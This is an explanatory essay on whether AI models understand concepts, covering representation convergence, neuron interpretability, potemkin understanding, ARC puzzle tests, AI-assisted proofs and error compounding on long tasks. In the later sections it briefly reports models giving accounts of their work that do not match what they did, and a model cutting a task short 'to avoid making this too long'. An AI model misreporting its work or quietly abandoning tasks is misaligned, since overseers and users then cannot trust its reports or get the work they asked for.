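If learning from data leads networks towards the structure of the world, networks that learn from different data should come to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) called this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts are like different shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues argued that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of that world. If so, the concepts of different AI systems might differ less from each other, and perhaps less from ours, than the phrase "alien intelligence" suggests.

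Comparing two networks number by number would be pointless. The fifth number in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other, although the distances between items may still be similar, as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k = 10 nearest items in network A, N_A(i), and in network B, N_B(i). The similarity of the networks is the average, over all items, of

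|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by measuring how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. The score is 1 if the neighbours are always the same and 0 if they never overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models, even though the two kinds had been trained separately. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Random neighbours would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counted as strong agreement.

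Studies in 2026 showed how much depends on the measure:

| Study | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) | Neighbours among up to a million items | The trend towards convergence weakens as the sample grows |
| Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | Similarity after correcting for the size of the networks | Agreement about neighbours remains, but agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappears |
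| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) | The network of shortest links that joins all the items | Agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but is much weaker for exact distances |
| *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) | Why the other tests disagree | The shortest-link measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour one, and global convergence is still an open question |

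The neighbour test gets harder as the sample grows. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a spaniel on a beach may be any other dogs, but among a million they may all be spaniels on beaches. Two networks can both group dogs together but differ on which dogs are most alike. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, an overlap of about 1% between two networks' nearest neighbours in such a large sample can be far above chance and still show only partial, coarse agreement.

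Gröger and colleagues corrected for a different problem, which is that wider or deeper networks can score higher simply because of their size. They randomly re-matched the items many times to see what scores would arise by chance, and used these to adjust the real score. They concluded that networks converge only on which things are close to each other, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the overall agreement may have disappeared because their correction used the highest score over all the layers. However, overall agreement had been in doubt from the start. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, a measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

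The best-supported conclusion is only that separately trained networks increasingly match, at least roughly, in which things they represent as similar. This could come from the structure of the world, or from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions, and so chose what to record.

Comparing models with brains gives more direct evidence about whether machines represent things as people do. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read, then test how well a model's activations for the same sentences predict it. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models, and the best ones predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted in some recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better. But Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of the match came from how the data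 were divided into training and test sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, they could predict it better with a trivial measure of how close together in time two recordings were than with the language models.

According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis predicts that if brains and models approach the same representation of reality, whatever makes models more alike, such as size and ability, should also make them more like brains. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that models that predicted words better also matched the brain's language areas better, but this link faded once models surpassed people at prediction. This is some evidence that the most capable models are moving away from the human way of processing language, though the language areas handle only part of what people do when they understand a text.

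### The dispute over how legible networks are

All these studies depend on being able to interpret what happens inside networks. Researchers have argued for years about how hard that is, and an essay published in October 2026 drew much wider attention to the question. A neuron in a network is a unit that computes a single number, and many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is different from a neuron responding to several things, which can have other causes.

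In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to make the case for it years earlier. He now thinks that most neurons start by detecting one thing and extend step by step to related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The result looks arbitrary unless one has seen how it developed. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimated that about 90% of these units had one main function. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as a single function.

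*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that another OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Other specialists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

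In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons did. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

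In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, nobody can trace 286,000 of them by hand to see how the model produced one word.

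*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these stood for something related to the fact.

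Part of the disagreement may be about where in a model to look. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the activations that pass from layer to layer, where space is limited, but not in the neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also points out that there is no public evidence on whether the Goodfire methods work on the leading companies' unpublished models.

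Readable neurons would make it much easier to find out whether a model understands something, but they would not be enough to show that it does. Each rule in the Othello network's "bag" and each turn in a taxi model's directions may be easy to describe, but whether the pieces form a coherent board or an impossible map depends on how they fit together. So far, researchers have worked this out in detail mostly for small networks and for selected examples in large ones.

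## What models' mistakes and mathematical proofs show

Researchers can trace only a small part of what a large model does, so they also judge its understanding by what it gets right and wrong. Since 2025, researchers have documented mistakes that seem impossible for anyone who knows the concept involved, but models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

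GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to complete a verse in that scheme and, when asked, said that its own words didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

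Their argument starts from the reason exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (it should be 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

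if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly must understand it. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. Exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

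The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples of it were valid, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example to make it valid or invalid. The models got just over a quarter of the judgements wrong, when guessing would have got half wrong. (The paper gives this rate as 0.55, because it doubles the error so that guessing scores 1.) They got 40% of the examples they produced and 40% of the edits wrong.

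In another experiment, a model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so in fewer than 2%.

Giving a correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. To test this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct judgements before they credited a model with a concept. The model's later answers about that concept were only modestly better under this stricter requirement.

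The researchers have a weaker answer to the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They give examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but they did not test a comparison group of people. Some of the tasks look hard. The researchers relied on behavioural scientists to judge whether forum posts about personal quarrels showed particular biases, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it in a stranger's story. Even the failure to rhyme might have a human parallel, since a person who has learned English only from books could define a rhyme perfectly and then pair "cough" with "though". Language models learn mostly from written tokens, so their failure to rhyme may have more to do with what they can perceive than with whether they have the concept.

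All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are out of date. The most similar test of newer models uses abstract puzzles with rules simple enough for a computer to check every answer.

### The intended rule or a shortcut

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute uses ConceptARC, an easier set built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of the ConceptARC puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

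Two years later, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 73% for people. The researchers also asked models to state the rule they had found, to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way.

In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids as numbers that stood for colours. It proposed sorting the objects by size, using the colour numbers to break ties, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and picked the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

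| Model | Correct grids, from text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule found, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

These figures are for models that could also run Python programs. Among people's correct answers, only about 7% came with an unintended or wrong rule, though the researchers couldn't classify another 19%. On text, then, a model's score overstated its ability at this sort of abstraction. On images the score understated it, because models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

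The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw pictures. Someone given a page of digits might also start sorting them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. An unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake in logic, but such rules do show that the models often looked for patterns in numbers where people looked for objects.

In September 2026 the same group applied the potemkin test to newer models. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on 400 ARC puzzles. Each model had to solve each puzzle in the usual way and also pass five extra tests: write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting one. The three American models solved 84–89%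 of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 38–58% of them. No model passed all five on more than 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers had made by hand.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Another part is unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of these were the same puzzles. The researchers then took 20 puzzles on which it had passed every test and gave it either the five different tests once each or the same test five times. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tests and in 20.2% with the same test. GPT-5.4 therefore failed almost as often when it only had to use the rule in the same way again, which looks more like unreliable use of a concept than a hollow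 concept.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program for a rule, its wrong answers on other tests agreed with that program only about 21% of the time. A correct program disagrees with most wrong answers by definition, so this figure adds little beyond confirming that a model can state a rule correctly in one conversation and break it in another. As in the original study, nobody gave people the same tests, and many people who can solve these puzzles couldn't write the program.

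*PotARCin* mostly used low settings for how long the models could reason, and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but tested only openly available models, which are weaker. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The best models therefore seem to have mastered some rules and to apply others inconsistently.

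Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. The models represented puzzles similarly when they involved similar operations, such as moving or recolouring objects, even if their rules and scenes were very different. They grouped puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", much less clearly. So these models do form abstractions, but not always the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. It is not yet known how large the gaps are in the leading models of late 2026.

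### Theorems that nobody had proved

Those leading models have also produced mathematical results that are hard to dismiss as a façade. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

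The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can be from a simple estimate. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error cannot grow much faster than the square root of the given number.

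Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

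Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another old conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. They look almost alike, but there are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, and mathematicians had long suspected that there are none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs confirm this suspicion. Anthropic's shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows at least as fast as exp(k(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant k > 0. OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n.

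### Why retrieval and interpolation explain the proofs poorly

Retrieval can't explain these results, since there was no known proof to retrieve. A mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been working without AI on a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that his proof became public only after Alpöge's announcement, and that within hours readers had reported problems in it.

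The suggestion that Claude interpolated between known proofs is more serious, but interpolation works best where being nearly right is good enough, as when averaging neighbouring rows in the table of falls to estimate a value between them. Averaging two proofs gives nothing useful, because a single invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. If Claude had merely written plausible-looking mathematics and got one line in a million wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors.

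Lean reports errors, so a model can keep trying until none are left. A sceptic can use this to explain why the final text has no mistakes, but it doesn't explain how the system found a route to the theorem, because Lean rejects a bad step without suggesting a better one. If a proof required only 50 decisions with ten plausible options for each, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to try. A system that succeeds must have some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones before working them out. In a human mathematician, that ability would count as a large part of understanding the subject.

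*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge also describes the ideas behind the proof. Alpöge traces it back to an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times over a function is zero at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers, because that would require something like a derivative for them. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge says this step would astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude made tens of such contributions.

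The Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results that OpenAI released in October, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband, Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning an error-correcting code, a standard tool in such proofs. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she adds that it is neither of the two codes one might have expected and calls it "alien craziness".

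Models and human mathematicians both build on earlier work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio noted, in remarks that Torres summarises, that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. One can still describe this as recombining training data, or "interpolation". But if that word covers adapting Stepanov's argument to a setting where its central tool does not exist, it no longer distinguishes machines from people. Aaronson (2026) used the old insult "stochastic parrots" ironically in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note explaining the irony.

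### How much the machine did

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects that AI didn't prove the hypothesis alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that any current model could have proved it without him. Alpöge's account partly supports this. He says he chose to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and found the right setting for them, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

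In Chen and colleagues' terms, the Riemann proof is evidence about a distributed system of Alpöge, Claude and Lean. Crediting the whole achievement to the trained model would be a mistake. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little human help, since most of them, according to Torres, came from a single prompt. An August 2026 paper from Anthropic on the zeros of the zeta function is an intermediate case. Anthropic names Claude as the author and credits it with the argument, but a person posed the problem and guided the investigation.

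Success in mathematics also does not show how well a model understands anything else. Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as Lean does for proofs, and no similar program exists for wedding plans.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

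On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than 7,200 people signed it within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The declaration mainly argues that mathematics exists to produce understanding and pass it on to future generations, so a race to collect correct answers could damage the community that produces good problems. The medallists also worried about plagiarism, hurried announcements and results appearing faster than people can understand them.

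Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians first relied on geometric constructions, then on symbolic calculation, and later on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. Nguyen expects people to interpret machine proofs together, and thinks this will force them to decide what is worth understanding.

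The comparison with finite simple groups holds only in part. Nobody may have understood that whole proof, but people wrote every part of it, and somebody understood each part. When Moshkovitz read the Unique Games proof, it seemed that no person yet understood it or almost any of the other October results. The same was true of most of the Riemann proof when it came out. Alpöge released only the code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

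After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such results should not count as proofs. In their view, a proof has to be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share its ideas and learn from them. It also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word, since they can in principle check it themselves. Mathematicians used to say that ordinary proofs are trustworthy because one could turn them into formal ones, in which every step is explicit. De Toffoli and Duede think that a flood of formal proofs that people can't follow is a reason to rethink that ideal.

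They are right that no one can learn *why* the hypothesis is true from 17 million lines of code. Their point about relying on other people's word is less convincing, because anyone can run the checkers on the Riemann proof, and a programmer who trusts none of them can write another. Calling the result a "proof" or a "certified theorem" is a choice of words that doesn't change the fact that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true.

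In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says he would certainly be interested if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true. He cites a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, so people didn't invent this standard to console themselves after machines became good at proving theorems.

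### Whether the machine understands its own proof

All these writers are mainly concerned with what *people* understand. If nobody understands a proof, it doesn't follow that there was no understanding behind it. A mathematician with terrible handwriting may understand a proof that nobody else can read, while a student who copies a proof from a textbook may not understand it even though other people do. Most of the Riemann proof might be obscure to people because Claude understood nothing, or because it understood a great deal and nobody has yet put it into readable form.

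If understanding is an ability, one test of whether a model understands its proof is what else it can do with it, such as say which steps matter, answer questions about them, simplify the argument, or use its main idea on another problem. There is some evidence that models can do such things. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow the Unique Games paper, she asked GPT-6 Astra what one of the paper's central components achieved, and it gave reasonable answers by combining claims from throughout the paper. Claude's August paper has a section on variants and extensions of its main argument. Alpöge says the method for the Riemann hypothesis easily extends to a more general version, which the released code also proves, though his statement does not make clear how much of that extension was Claude's.

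There is weaker evidence that models can explain mathematics well. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost unreadable, with irrelevant citations and earlier results included without explaining why they applied. Similarly, Idrissi finds that the models he uses in his research write paragraphs that each look reasonable, but the text as a whole has no clear direction, and the key point may be hidden in a turn of phrase. A model may also write a lot of sensible mathematics around one bad step, such as using a theorem in a case it doesn't cover. He has seen little sign that models can develop a theory over a long period or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

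A model's explanation may not match its proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. Similarly, Claude added two numbers by one method and described another. In Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude describes the research behind its August paper, using the logs of its own runs. Logs are a better basis than a model's unaided description of itself, but Claude chose what to include and rewrote it to be readable.

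Plenty of good mathematicians write badly, so bad exposition doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. But it weakens the case that models understand their proofs as people do, because a human mathematician normally has to organise a long argument around a few main ideas to find it. A model can keep track of far more detail and may not need to. Testing for understanding on a model-based account would require looking inside the model to see whether it represents such ideas, since the proofs alone cannot show this.

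### What the mistakes and the proofs say about competence

The proofs and the mistakes conflict less than they seem to, because failed attempts count against a model in the puzzle tests but not in research with a proof checker, which discards them. A system with a 1% chance of finding a key step on each attempt has a more than 99.99% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. In the puzzle tests, where a single mistake means failure, a model that is right 95% of the time will get through five tests without a mistake only 77% of the time. The same model could therefore prove a famous theorem and fail a coloured-grid puzzle. The gap is probably also exaggerated, since most of the mistakes came from older or weaker models with little time to reason, while the proofs came from the best models with a great deal of time.

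Part of the contrast is likely to remain, because human abilities come in familiar combinations. People who can prove a theorem in number theory can also follow a simple rule about shapes, and people who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually produce a rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it is unsafe to infer one ability from another when a model does well. It is just as unsafe when a model does badly. A critic who saw GPT-4o fail at a rhyme and concluded that systems of that general type could not do serious mathematics would have been proved wrong within two years.

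The proofs are strong evidence of competence in mathematics, at least for a model working with a checker. That the same model might misapply a rule elsewhere is not a good reason to deny it that competence. The mistakes suggest that this competence is less tightly connected to other abilities than it would be in a person. That fits Freeborn's description of machine understanding as "fractured", and the tendency of large models to keep rough heuristics alongside general rules. On an ability-based account of understanding, models differ from people in the pattern and reliability of their abilities, and better training could reduce the difference.

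## Why long tasks are harder than short ones

Small differences in reliability matter much more in long tasks than in short ones. A model that misapplies a rule once in 100 uses looks nearly perfect on a quiz, but it will usually fail a task that requires applying the rule 100 times without a mistake. This calculation applies only if the model can never recover from a mistake, so it does not support some critics' conclusion that language models cannot do long work at all.

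### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", in which "autoregressive" refers to writing one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model's chance of making no mistakes falls exponentially as its answer gets longer. The same is true of tasks made of larger steps, such as lines of a program or actions on a computer. If a model gets 99% of steps right, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

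Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step lets the model complete tasks ten times as long, but the same gain would hardly show on a test of short questions.

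The formula assumes that errors are independent. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that LeCun's slides state this condition, and Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a model gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps is again about 90%.

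Catching errors only as they happen postpones the decline, and the chance that the work is correct is back down to 37% after 1,000 steps. A model that can return to old errors and repair them may keep that chance from falling toward zero. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and that each step after an error has a 10% chance of repairing it. The probability that the work is correct then levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 91%, however long the task. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but argues that it may not describe systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker, because their errors may be recoverable.

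There is evidence that models recover from errors. To have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a fatal error, a model can make only about one such error per 100,000 tokens. Reasoning models often reach the right answer after a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, more plausibly because they correct mistakes along the way than because they make so few. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, reports that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed.

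### When the model already has the plan

A model can fail at a long task because it lacks some knowledge, because it chose a bad plan, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes the first two causes. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn correct if the total changed by the right amount, so a mistake in one turn did not automatically make the next one wrong.

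All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had stayed at 99% accuracy, the chance would have been 86%, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the model had made mistakes earlier in it. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Even when all the previous answers were correct, models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect when all the previous answers were correct,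 but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from learning to predict text. A page with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a good predictor that has made some mistakes will tend to make more. This failure does seem to reflect the training objective, since the same models add correctly when the earlier sums on the page are right.

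Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their thinking were as accurate on the hundredth turn after a history of only errors as after a history with none. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, or because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that answered immediately, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

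Reasoning also let models do more within a single turn. When given many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add up over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one for every 10,000 numbers.

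A person adding 2,000 numbers by hand would probably make mistakes too, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand addition. But Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the models that answered immediately got worse. A model that tends to copy its own mistakes can fail differently from a person even when both have the same underlying competence.

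### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took failures on long tasks as evidence about models' ability to reason. They tested models on four puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

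On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder versions, but beyond some number of disks or pieces, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

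*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, a full list soon becomes very long. The last column below gives the chance that an imaginary model that gets each move right 99% of the time would write a flawless list.

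| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so they couldn't have completed a 13-disk puzzle. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and the limit can't explain that. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

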